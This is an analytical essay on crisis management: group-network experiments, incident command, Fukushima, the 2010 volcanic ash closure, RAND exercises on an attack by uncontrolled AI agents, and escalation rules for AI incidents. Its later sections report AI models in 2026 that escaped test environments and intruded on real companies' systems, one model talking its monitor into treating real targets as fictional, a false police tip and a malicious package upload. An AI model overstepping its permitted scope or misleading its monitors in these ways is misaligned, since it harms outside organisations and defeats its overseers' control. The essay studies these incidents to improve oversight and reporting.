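The experiment closest to an unfamiliar crisis is *Coding Noise in a Task-Oriented Group* (1953), by Macy, Christie and Luce. Each member of a group of five had several marbles and had to find the colour that everyone shared. At first the marbles were plain, and the groups soon did well. The researchers then handed out cloudy, streaked marbles with no obvious names. One person's "greenish" might be another's "pale blue", and errors rose sharply in all the networks. The circle groups gradually agreed on descriptions and recovered most of their accuracy. The wheel groups kept making many more mistakes.

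This is probably because people in the circle could see from their neighbours' replies that they had misunderstood each other. In the wheel, everyone described the marbles to one person and had no way of checking what their words meant to anyone else. Responders have the same difficulty when a hospital reports a "system failure" and a cyber agency has to guess whether that means a crash, an intrusion or a wrong dose. A central office that only collects reports may not notice that people are using the same word for different things.

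Modern experiments complicate this result. *Shared language in the team network-performance association* (Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt, 2023) reports that people who can talk directly develop a common language sooner, but that a language helps performance more when it develops slowly, across gaps in communication. A follow-up study by Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026) asked new teams to identify symbols. Inventing shorthand terms helped them develop a common language faster and reduced misunderstanding. Crisis teams could do the same with little effort by agreeing on names for the things they repeatedly have to describe.

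The largest recent study, *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems* (Shore, Bernstein and Jang, 2019), assigned 1,620 people to seven kinds of network and gave them tasks in which they had to abandon a poor solution for a very different one. Centralisation helped, which is evidence against concluding from the marble experiment that novelty always calls for decentralised groups. The results may differ because the marble groups had to agree on what they were looking at, while the later groups had to drop an idea that was holding them back.

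*Facts and Figuring* (2014) reports an experiment in which groups of 16 shared clues to solve a whodunit on a platform developed for the US Defense Department. Some networks placed people in tight clusters and others did not. Clustering led people to gather a wider range of facts but propose a narrower range of theories. A crisis centre might therefore connect people closely while they collect information, then have separate teams develop explanations before comparing conclusions.

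These findings are a doubtful guide to a national crisis. The early groups had four or five members and no leader, and nobody told them how their network was arranged. Hiltz notes that real groups usually know who is in charge and can speak to everyone at once. The students could not be hurt, could not bring in outsiders, and knew that an answer existed. *Team Network and Performance* (Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt) says that the best network is unknown for problems without a defined set of solutions.

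The experiments are more useful for showing how a group can fail, since overload and misunderstood words plausibly cause trouble at any scale. Some field evidence supports this. *Calling The Dead* (2023) used radio traffic from responders at the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, to simulate the loss of personnel. Radio lets anyone talk to anyone, but a few people can still end up doing most of the coordinating, and losing them did the most damage. The groups adapted, sometimes quite well, whereas Leavitt's students could not because he controlled the slots.

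### How the Incident Command System divides decisions

The Incident Command System is meant to avoid Perrow's dilemma by centralising the aims and leaving much of the method to the people doing the work. Californian fire agencies developed it after wildfires in 1970 killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings. During those fires, crews from different services had struggled with incompatible radios, terms and chains of command.

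An incident commander sets objectives for the next period, often 12 hours, and everyone works from the same action plan. Each supervisor directs between three and seven people, ideally five. At that ratio, a commander can direct 125 workers through two layers of supervisors, with 5 in the first and 25 in the second. The structure is modular, so one officer may do everything at a car crash, while the commander at a large wildfire adds sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, and closes them when they are no longer useful.

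If several bodies hold legal authority, they can form a unified command. For example, a fire service, a police force and a port authority would each name a commander. The three commanders would agree on one set of objectives and one plan, which a single operations chief would carry out. Each body keeps its legal powers, so the arrangement works only if they can agree.

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, in *The Incident Command System* (2001), studied a large Californian fire department and found that its incident command system was more flexible than it looks on an organisation chart. Officers built and dismantled the structure as a fire changed, and let crews depart from standard procedures within limits. They could trust the crews to do this because the crews had trained together and knew what the others were likely to do.

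The results were less encouraging when responders had less in common. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined how urban search and rescue teams used the system in nine disasters. It worked best when its users already formed a community, the demands were routine to them and few new groups had formed to help. It worked less well with volunteers and with organisations that had not trained in it. Moynihan's comparison of the responses to a poultry disease and Hurricane Katrina pointed to the same conclusion.

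This limitation is serious because an unprecedented crisis tends to lack all three conditions. The system still gives responders a common vocabulary and a rule for adding people, and the marble experiment suggests that these are useful. But a software company that first sees the system during an emergency may get little practical use from it, even though fire crews use it well every summer.

### Planning and improvisation

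Disaster researchers have long complained that planners treat improvisation as a failure. *Planning to improvise* argues that planners still favour centralised command and discourage creativity, even though decades of research have documented how much effective responses depend on improvisation. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* treats improvisation as a distinct capacity and cites the view that an event requiring no improvisation is probably not a disaster.

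New York on September 11 is the usual example. Several hundred thousand people left lower Manhattan by boat within hours, although no plan for such an evacuation existed. Ferry and tugboat crews began it themselves. The Coast Guard then called for every available boat and relaxed some of its normal rules instead of trying to direct each crossing. The city's emergency operations centre was in a building that collapsed that afternoon. Officials set up a new one on a pier that already had space and equipment ready for a bioterrorism exercise planned for the next day.

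Improvisation suited this case because boat crews knew the harbour, the task was obvious, and one captain's mistake would not have stopped the others. In a chemical plant, an unauthorised change to one valve can endanger the whole site. *When Plans Meet Reality* (Rannene, Olivier-Maget and colleagues, 2025) reports that industries with strict safety procedures are wary of improvisation for this reason. The review also finds that improvising because of poor preparation is risky, and that staff improvise more readily when they already know the tasks and the aims. It finds little research on how improvised actions affect existing plans at hazardous industrial sites.

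*Discipline and agility in a crisis*, from the British health think tank the King's Fund, offers a workable rule: frontline teams may change how they work if the change is safe, does not obstruct their partners and serves the common aims. The first condition is hard to apply when a technology is failing in a new way, because there may be nobody who knows what is safe.

### Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 was a hard test of these ideas. Three reactors were failing at once, much of the plant had no electricity, and the operator's headquarters and government ministers were more than 200 kilometres away in Tokyo. A government committee and a separate commission appointed by parliament investigated the accident and published their final reports in July 2012.

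Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, wrote that the accident resulted from management failure and was not a "normal accident", because the plant's owner, TEPCO, had ignored warnings. TEPCO had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not act on the figure in time. In Wildavsky's terms, anticipation failed even though some people in the company knew of the danger.

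Even so, the response was unfamiliar. Regulators had told designers that they need not consider a long loss of all mains and generator power, because it would soon be restored. TEPCO had written its emergency manuals on the assumption that operators could read their instruments. When the tsunami flooded the generators and batteries, the control room shared by the first two reactors went dark, and staff took batteries from cars to get a few gauges working. Officials were supposed to coordinate from a centre 5 kilometres away, but it had lost most of its communications and had no filters against radioactive dust. They abandoned it on 15 March.

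Within two hours of the tsunami, the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, asked his staff to look into pumping water into the reactors with fire engines, which no manual covered. But the emergency plan had given every team a defined role, and this job belonged to none of them. The government committee found that nobody took charge of it for hours, and water reached the first reactor only at about four the next morning. Yoshida had the right idea and the authority to order it, but his organisation was not used to working outside the plan.

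Intervention from Tokyo mostly made the technical work harder. Workers needed to release steam from the first reactor's containment before the pressure broke it, but they had no power for the valves, and radiation was rising. Prime Minister Naoto Kan's office did not understand the delay and suspected TEPCO of stalling. The industry minister formally ordered the release at 6.50 a.m. on 12 March, and Kan arrived by helicopter about 20 minutes later to press for it. Neither step made the valves easier to open, and workers did not get them open until that afternoon. The parliamentary commission concluded that the visit took up the plant managers' time and confused the chain of command.

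That evening Yoshida's staff began pumping seawater into the first reactor because they had run out of fresh water. In Tokyo, Kan and his advisers were still discussing whether seawater might restart the nuclear reaction. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office called Yoshida and told him to stop until the government agreed, and headquarters supported the instruction. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to ignore the order he was about to give. He then ordered a halt loudly enough for headquarters to hear over the video link, but the pumping continued.

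Yoshida's decision is the most famous local decision of the accident, and it was right given what he knew. But it probably did not save the reactor, because later analysis found that most of the fuel had melted by that morning. The decision shows more clearly how the link between the plant and the government had broken down. The parliamentary commission found that headquarters, which should have given the plant technical help, had largely become a messenger for the prime minister's office.

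Local judgement also failed more than once. The first reactor had a cooling system that could work without pumps. It had stopped, but people at the plant and at headquarters believed for hours that it was running. None of the operators on duty had ever used it. In the early hours of 13 March, operators at the third reactor shut down the last working cooling pump because they feared it would break. They expected to switch to another water supply, but could not lower the pressure enough to use it. Yoshida did not learn of this for about an hour, and the reactor received no water for nearly seven hours.

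The government committee contrasted this with Fukushima Daini, which the same tsunami hit 12 kilometres to the south. Staff there checked that the next source of water worked before they stopped using the current one, and all the reactors shut down safely. Daini had kept one of its outside power lines, so its managers could see their gauges and had a much easier task. Still, the check required no special equipment, and a plant manager can insist on it in any emergency.

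Some decisions did belong in Tokyo, because only the government could order a mass evacuation. It did so in widening circles of 3, 10 and 20 kilometres. But orders alone were not enough here either. The parliamentary commission found that only about a fifth of residents in the town beside the plant knew of the accident when the first evacuation order went out. It also found that at least 60 patients from hospitals and care homes died by the end of March in connection with the evacuation. Somebody nearby had to find hospitals that would take the patients and buses with beds to move them.

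On 15 March, Kan went to TEPCO's head office and set up a joint headquarters there for ministers and company managers, partly because he believed TEPCO meant to abandon the plant. The parliamentary commission later found no evidence that it did. The joint headquarters was still useful, because officials could now watch the video link to the plant instead of waiting for someone to relay the news.

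The Fukushima accident suggests dividing decisions between local staff and central command according to subject. Plant staff were best placed to decide how to cool a reactor, provided that someone checked their assumptions. Tokyo was the right place to order evacuations, find supplies and take legal responsibility for an unpopular step. Japan wrote part of this division into law in 2012, when parliament created a new nuclear regulator and barred the prime minister from overruling its technical judgements in an emergency.

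## Recognising that a threat is new and changing the response

The engineers at Fukushima knew within hours that their manuals did not cover what was happening. Responders do not always find out so quickly. This matters because a common compromise is for a government to keep both scenario plans and response networks, and to switch from the plans to the networks when an event turns out to be new.

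### Two modes

Howitt and Leonard have worked out the compromise in most detail. In Mode R, for routine emergencies, a leader who has usually risen through expertise and good past performance gives orders down a hierarchy and carries out existing plans quickly. In Mode C, for crises, nobody is an expert in the whole problem. Leaders therefore seek advice from people with different kinds of knowledge, decide jointly with agencies they may never have worked with, and improvise, because the usual tactics may fail or make things worse. They must also accept that they will make some mistakes. Howitt and Leonard want leaders who can work in either mode, which LoBianco calls being "ambidextrous".

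Using the wrong mode is harmful in both familiar and unfamiliar crises. A fire chief who convened a panel of advisers at an ordinary house fire would lose the house. In an unfamiliar crisis, a chief who gave quick, confident orders might send crews into a danger nobody had identified.

Switching from one kind of response to the other is the weak point, because someone has to notice in time whether the event is familiar or new. Howitt considers helping leaders do this a central part of his teaching. Recognising a new threat is hard partly because the people in charge earned their positions in familiar emergencies. Domestic Preparedness describes an analysis of past incidents that found five common pitfalls for leaders, the first of which was getting locked into a narrow view. Health officials at first mistook COVID-19 for a more familiar kind of outbreak, and the operators at Three Mile Island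 made a similar mistake.

### The ash cloud of 2010

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted forcefully on 14 April 2010, and its ash reached Scotland by early the next morning. Volcanic ash can stop jet engines, as it did to several engines on a British Airways flight over Indonesia in 1982, so international guidance was to avoid ash at any concentration. Airlines flew around ash clouds tracked by nine advisory centres worldwide.

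This worked because ash usually drifts through quiet airspace, where aircraft can avoid it. In April 2010, settled weather kept the ash over some of the busiest airspace in the world, and aircraft could not fly around it. NATS, the British air traffic control provider, stopped clearing flights into the contaminated airspace at noon on 15 April, and other European countries also closed theirs. In a briefing written that May, Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (2016), admitted that no hard scientific evidence supported the zero limit. According to FlightGlobal, the industry had never managed to agree on a safe concentration. It had probably felt little pressure to do so, since the rule had always been easy to obey.

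The regulator saw the problem within about a day. On 16 April it set up a series of international conference calls with almost 100 organisations, including aircraft and engine manufacturers, airlines, meteorologists and geologists. It asked them whether aircraft could safely fly through a little ash. Gathering evidence and reaching agreement took the next four days.

Britain flew an instrumented aircraft on 15 April, and six ground-based lasers also detected ash. The German research aircraft described in *Airborne observations of the Eyjafjalla volcano ash cloud over Europe* did not begin measuring until 19 April. Over the weekend, airliners without passengers flew behind the British research aircraft, and engineers inspected their engines before and after. On 18 April, the engine manufacturers asked for more data. European transport ministers agreed the next day to divide the sky into three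 zones, but the manufacturers had not yet accepted any ash limit above zero.

They did so on the afternoon of 20 April. The regulator's board met 45 minutes later, and British airspace reopened at 10 p.m., five days and ten hours after it had closed. Aircraft could not fly where the air held more than 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. They could fly with extra inspections between 0.2 and 2 milligrams, and as normal below 0.2.

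Several organisations took credit for this. The chief executive of the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, said "we achieved what often takes years in 96 hours" in *Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive*. Airbus said it had started the discussions itself, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus statement over volcanic ash study*. The regulator could not have set a credible limit without the manufacturers, whoever started the discussions.

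The closure led to more than 100,000 cancelled flights and cost airlines an estimated $1.7 billion in revenue, according to *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. The daily loss rose from about $200 million at the start to $400 million at the peak. *The Economic Impacts of Air Travel Restrictions Due to Volcanic Ash* (2010), a report by Oxford Economics for Airbus, estimated that the world economy lost $4.7 billion over the week. It also estimated that Kenya lost more than $7 million in flower exports, and reported that BMW and Nissan suspended some car production because parts had not arrived. Both reports come from the aviation industry or a consultant working for it, and their estimates overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice.

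Closing the airspace first and then looking for a better limit seems to have been reasonable. Critics called the shutdown an overreaction, and airlines' own test flights had found no damage. But five Finnish fighter jets had flown on 15 April, and some of their engines appeared to have severe ash damage. The British research aircraft also found some patches with dangerous concentrations of ash. *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles* (Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues, 2011) reports that the ash was unusually fine-grained and proposes a procedure for assessing the risk quickly in future eruptions.

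Finding the limit may have taken longer than it had to. Alex Bristol, a senior manager at NATS, thought the decision might ideally have come about 24 hours earlier. At the peak rate of loss, that extra day cost airlines about $400 million in revenue, before subtracting what they saved on fuel. Preparation might have saved more. In 2009, the British government had dropped this kind of Icelandic eruption from its assessment of major risks, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*. A parliamentary committee later criticised the government for often seeking scientific advice only after an emergency had begun, as UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) records. A scenario plan might have led someone to ask the manufacturers about safe ash concentrations before the eruption.

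The improvised limit soon became routine. ICAO, the United Nations aviation body that had issued the original guidance, called the new limits "experimental thresholds" and set up a task force with members from 19 countries to examine them. When the Icelandic volcano Grímsvötn erupted in May 2011, regulators applied the three zones from the start. The disruption lasted only a few days, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *A history of ash and aviation*, though the ash affected much less of British airspace than before. British airlines can now fly through ash concentrations of 2 to 4 milligrams if the Civil Aviation Authority has accepted their safety case.

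### When to drop the plan

Responders rarely know for certain that a plan does not fit, so they have to decide how much doubt is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the plan does not fit. If it does not and they follow it anyway, they lose *L*₁. If it does fit and they drop it, they lose *L*₀. The average losses are:

following the plan: *p* × *L*₁

dropping the plan: (1 − *p*) × *L*₀

Dropping the plan is better when *p* × *L*₁ is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*₀, which is the same as

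*p* > *L*₀ ÷ (*L*₀ + *L*₁)

Suppose that dropping a good plan does 2 units of harm and following a bad one does 18. Responders should then drop the plan if the chance that it does not fit is above 2 ÷ 20, or 10 per cent. If they put that chance at 20 per cent, following the plan would do 3.6 units of harm on average and dropping it would do 1.6, so they should drop it even though it is probably the right plan.

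This is awkward for experienced officers, whose instinct that an event is routine will usually be correct. Suppose, roughly in line with Howitt's estimate, that 20 of every 1,000 events are new, and that a warning sign, such as instruments that contradict each other, appears in 90 per cent of new events and 10 per cent of routine ones. It would then appear in 18 new events and 98 routine ones, so the chance that an event with the sign was new would be 18 in 116, or about 16 per cent. The event would probably be routine, but 16 per cent is above the threshold for switching. Switching every time the sign appeared would waste 98 × 2, or 196, and save 18 × 18, or 324. However, staff who had seen about five false alarms for every real one might stop paying attention.

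When the plan is itself a precaution, wrongly dropping it can do more harm than wrongly keeping it. Grounding aircraft cost airlines about $0.4 billion a day at the peak of the ash crisis. If flying through dangerous ash for a day would do $3.6 billion of damage on average, an invented figure, dropping the ban makes sense only when the probability that the ash is safe to fly through exceeds 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 0.4), or 90 per cent. Regulators could therefore suspect that the zero limit was far too strict and still be right to keep it until they had better evidence.

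The formula also assumes that responders must choose now, but more information may be coming. In the example with a 20 per cent chance that the plan does not fit, dropping it immediately loses 1.6 on average. If a measurement due in an hour would settle the question, waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 1.6. A less reliable measurement would justify only a shorter wait. A conclusive measurement is most valuable when *p* is exactly at the threshold, because responders then have no reason to prefer either choice.

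They may also be able to switch partly. Suppose that keeping half the plan would lose 3 if the plan did not fit and 0.5 if it did. With *p* at 20 per cent, the average loss would be 0.6 + 0.4, or 1, which is lower than for either keeping the whole plan or switching completely. The three zones over Europe were a compromise of this kind, since the ban stayed in force only where there was most ash.

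*L*₁ also depends on what responders would do instead of following the plan. If following the wrong plan would cause harm of 20 and a well-prepared network would limit it to 2, *L*₁ is 18. If the network consisted of strangers who could limit the harm only to 16, *L*₁ would be 4 and the threshold would rise from 10 per cent to 33 per cent. A government that has neglected its contacts may therefore be right to stick with a doubtful plan for longer.

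In practice, the hardest part is getting anyone to think about *p* at all. One simple remedy would be for someone who is not running the response to ask at every briefing what the responders would expect to see if the plan did not fit, and whether anyone had seen it.

### An attack of unclear origin

The formula covers two choices, but an unfamiliar event may have several possible causes that each call for a different response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour RAND exercises on such a case, each with 11 to 14 participants. The players acted as the heads of the main American national security departments and had to advise the president on how to respond.

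In the first half, a cyberattack had hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without human control. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

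In all four groups, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so they could not switch only partly from one response to another on the most important decision.

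Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also made the players more inclined towards aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. This is understandable, but confronting China in the first week of the exercise would have been a serious mistake, since the players wanted its help in the second.

The groups found some measures that made sense no matter who was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted the United States could carry out a large, coordinated shutdown, and did not know which systems to disconnect first.

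Faced with an unprecedented crisis, the players wanted written playbooks for selective shutdowns and international cooperation, and a back channel to China set up in advance. Two groups also wanted a plan for talking to the public, although the players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspicious machines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that a participant in a similar exercise in Washington in April 2025 said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. The two views are compatible, because a government can write a procedure for shutting down a data centre without knowing why it might need to.

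The RAND exercises show how uncertainty affects choices better than they show how officials would recognise a new threat, because the organisers told the players the answer halfway through. In three of the four groups, most players were analysts and at most three were current or former officials. Smith and colleagues worked from notes of the discussions and did not measure whether any response would have limited the harm.

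### Triggers for AI incidents

Officials could start responding before they know the cause if they have already agreed on what should trigger a response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international coordination, and applies them to ten cases. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. Three kinds of event then call for escalation regardless of the harm that has followed: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over an AI system. For other incidents, assessors consider whether several share a cause, how severe the harm is, whether the harm crosses borders or can be reversed, and whether the incident was a near miss.

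Five of the ten cases met the criteria for escalation, including a cyber-espionage campaign in which a China-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two met the criteria for a lesser alert, including one in which an AI agent had investigated and publicly attacked a volunteer who rejected its code. Assessors would have discarded the other three. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an obvious role.

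The tests also exposed four weaknesses in existing rules, mainly the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI:

| Weakness | Example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger requires confirmed harm | Under SB 53, theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage | A short list of events that always count, as smallpox does under international health rules |
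| Officials assess each incident separately | Users of the Grok image generator made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent at the peak | Assess incidents with the same cause together |
| Developers cannot tell whether they have met the threshold | The AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without a measurable level | Several graded numbers, such as 10 per cent of users affected or 24 hours of disruption |
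| The rules assume an event with a beginning and an end | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Raise the alarm when the rate rises abnormally above a baseline |

The last alternative needs agreed categories of harm and continuous data, neither of which exists yet. Gomez and colleagues argue that triggers in general need both. A threshold is useless if nobody has defined what it measures, or if the people who could apply it never see the data. Better wording in the law would therefore solve only part of the problem.

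They also considered making intent a criterion, but left it out because assessors can rarely establish it early and do not need it to decide whether to escalate. International health rules likewise require countries to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. This approach helps with the difficulty in the RAND exercises, because officials can alert other governments before they know who launched an attack, even if they may need to know that before they retaliate.

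However, the first criterion could exclude serious incidents before anyone has confirmed their cause. In the RAND scenario, nobody confirmed for a week that AI was responsible, so a strict assessor might have discarded the incident at the start. The framework allows for different levels of confidence about the cause, and it would have to accept serious incidents when AI involvement is only suspected. One of the three discarded cases, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, was rejected partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

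Gomez and colleagues also rejected novelty as a criterion, arguing that it does not justify escalation by itself and that their questions about patterns and near misses already cover the relevant part. Britain's Amber Book, by contrast, treats a rare or unique event as a reason to involve ministers. The two positions are compatible because they serve different decisions. A new kind of incident may be too minor to need an international response, as the stray visa applications of 2026 probably were, though the near-miss question might have produced an alert about them. But officials do need to ask whether an event is new when deciding whether their existing plan fits, because they could involve everyone the escalation trigger calls for and still follow the wrong plan.

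The evidence for the eight criteria is preliminary. The team tested its own framework on ten incidents, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The team also did not estimate how many false alarms the criteria would produce in everyday use, which matters a lot if most incidents are routine.

### Using the plan for the familiar parts

Defenders of planning can reply that responders seldom need to choose between the two modes, because few crises are new in every respect. Procedures can deal with the familiar parts while a network works on the rest. Howitt and Leonard partly accept this. *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises* (Howitt, Leonard and Giles, 2017) describes a spectrum of increasing novelty, from routine emergencies to crises. *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (Snowden and Boone) begins with a police official who had to handle several kinds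 of situation at once after a gunman murdered seven people in a restaurant near Chicago in 1993.

The ash cloud is a good example of a divided response. Forecasters tracked the ash, controllers kept aircraft out of it and engineers inspected engines, all using existing skills and procedures. The network had to answer one new question, which was how much ash an engine could tolerate. The routine work did not interfere with answering it, and much of that work supplied the evidence.

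The response at Fukushima was harder to divide because no team was responsible for pumping in water with fire engines. When a response is divided, someone needs to look for such gaps. Both halves of the response may also need the same people, and an engineer busy following a checklist has little time to work out why it is failing.

A familiar procedure can also do damage if it rests on a wrong guess about the unfamiliar part of a threat. Armed forces plan to mobilise against hostile states, but in the RAND scenario, doing so could have deprived the United States of the cooperation it needed against the AI agents.

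Before starting a procedure, responders could therefore ask whether it would be right under every explanation they have not ruled out and, if not, whether they could undo it. Treating the injured is right whatever caused the attack. Grounding aircraft was reversible, since controllers could let them fly again within hours of a new limit being set. A military mobilisation would be wrong under some explanations and cannot be reliably undone, because another country may respond before it is called off.

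## Who can act when private companies hold the technology?

During the 2010 volcanic ash crisis, air traffic controllers could ground aircraft without the airlines' agreement. Officials have no comparable power over an advanced AI model. The developer can switch the model off, keeps the records of what it did, and employs most of the people who could explain those records. A government department may write "stop the model" into its plan, but it would have to ask the developer to do it. A response network without the developer would do little better, because its members might see the damage without knowing the cause.

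Private companies have controlled the technology in earlier crises too. BP and its contractors knew the leaking Deepwater Horizon well far better than officials did, but American law put the Coast Guard in charge of the response. Most governments have not decided who would take charge in an AI crisis, so in 2026 they depended heavily on companies to look for and report their own failures.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

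On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic checked the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reading them on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the test environment. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

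The review missed a fourth case. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model, Claude, read those. At five minutes a record, about 380 people would have needed a year to read them. An outside agency could hardly repeat such a search without the company's records and a capable AI model.

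Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. Google made sure the three companies knew but chose not to tell the public because it believed the companies had suffered no harm, according to the Greek news site Enikos. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had until then been one of the few developers not to disclose a lapse. Meta had confirmed a similar intrusion by one of its models in August, CNN reported.

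The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a different kind of test. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip on a police site saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade logging in or entering personal data but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went to spam and no investigator saw it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them. The company also told the White House.

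| Incident | Took place | Developer found out | Affected organisations heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three intrusions | from April | 24 July | 27 July, except one not yet reached | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September |
| Google, three intrusions | May | late July | by September | September |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

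In each of these cases, the developer or its testing firm could in practice stop the tests. Anthropic did so without waiting for an order, and the affected organisations could secure their own systems once they knew. Police or prosecutors could have opened an investigation, but only after the companies disclosed what had happened.

Companies are not always the first to notice a failure, though. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and the repository's security systems removed it after about an hour, apparently without anyone there knowing that an AI had written it. By then 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing, in which an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A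 government that tests models itself can therefore see some failures directly, although it still needs the developer to supply the model.

Publicity also served partly as a warning system. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own because OpenAI had published one, and Google learned of its three from Irregular after the same disclosure. If OpenAI had kept quiet, as Google later did, Anthropic might not have looked until much later. Google asked whether its own incidents had done any harm. That is a reasonable question about the three companies, but it ignores what other developers could have learned.

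A company's first explanation may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this account in September, after further experiments suggested that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One of its new monitoring systems would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. A government that had relied on the July account would have concentrated on network settings and overlooked the models' behaviour. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and METR's investigation should provide a check independent of the company's judgement. The initial agreement gives METR eight weeks, which is useful for learning from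 an incident but too slow for containing one.

### What a reporting deadline can do

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Based on the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, 81 in all. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have cut the total only to 75 days.

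Several governments now have such rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the deadlines for New York and California, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the European Commission's powers.

| Law | Deadline for a first report | Recipient | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable public authority | The office can alert the governor, legislature and other agencies; the attorney general can seek fines |
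| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state can seek fines, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU, AI Act | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission can evaluate the model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

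New York has the shorter standard reporting deadline of the two states, but neither law lets the office that receives a report order a model switched off. The Commission can go further and keep a model off the European market. That power works better against a dangerous product than against a test that gets out of control, because a model still in a laboratory is not yet on sale. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests at all because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's October report on the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

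The definitions also exclude many incidents. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so most of the 2026 cases would probably not have qualified, and the false tip looks too minor. A report to a state office also does not automatically reach the organisation that needs it, which for the false tip was a city police department.

A legal duty to report would still have helped in Google's case, where the company had known for weeks, if the law had covered intrusions without injury. A duty to monitor would have helped more with the Philadelphia tip. A developer required to check within a week what its agents had submitted to outside websites could have told the police in July. Such a rule would be expensive for a company running millions of tests, but it could be limited to tests with a live internet connection.

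Even a prompt report may leave out what other organisations need. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, although Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. Withholding the names is a sensible way to protect these organisations, but another city with a similar website would not know from the published account that it had anything to fix.

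### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. These organisations had about two months' head start before the company released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

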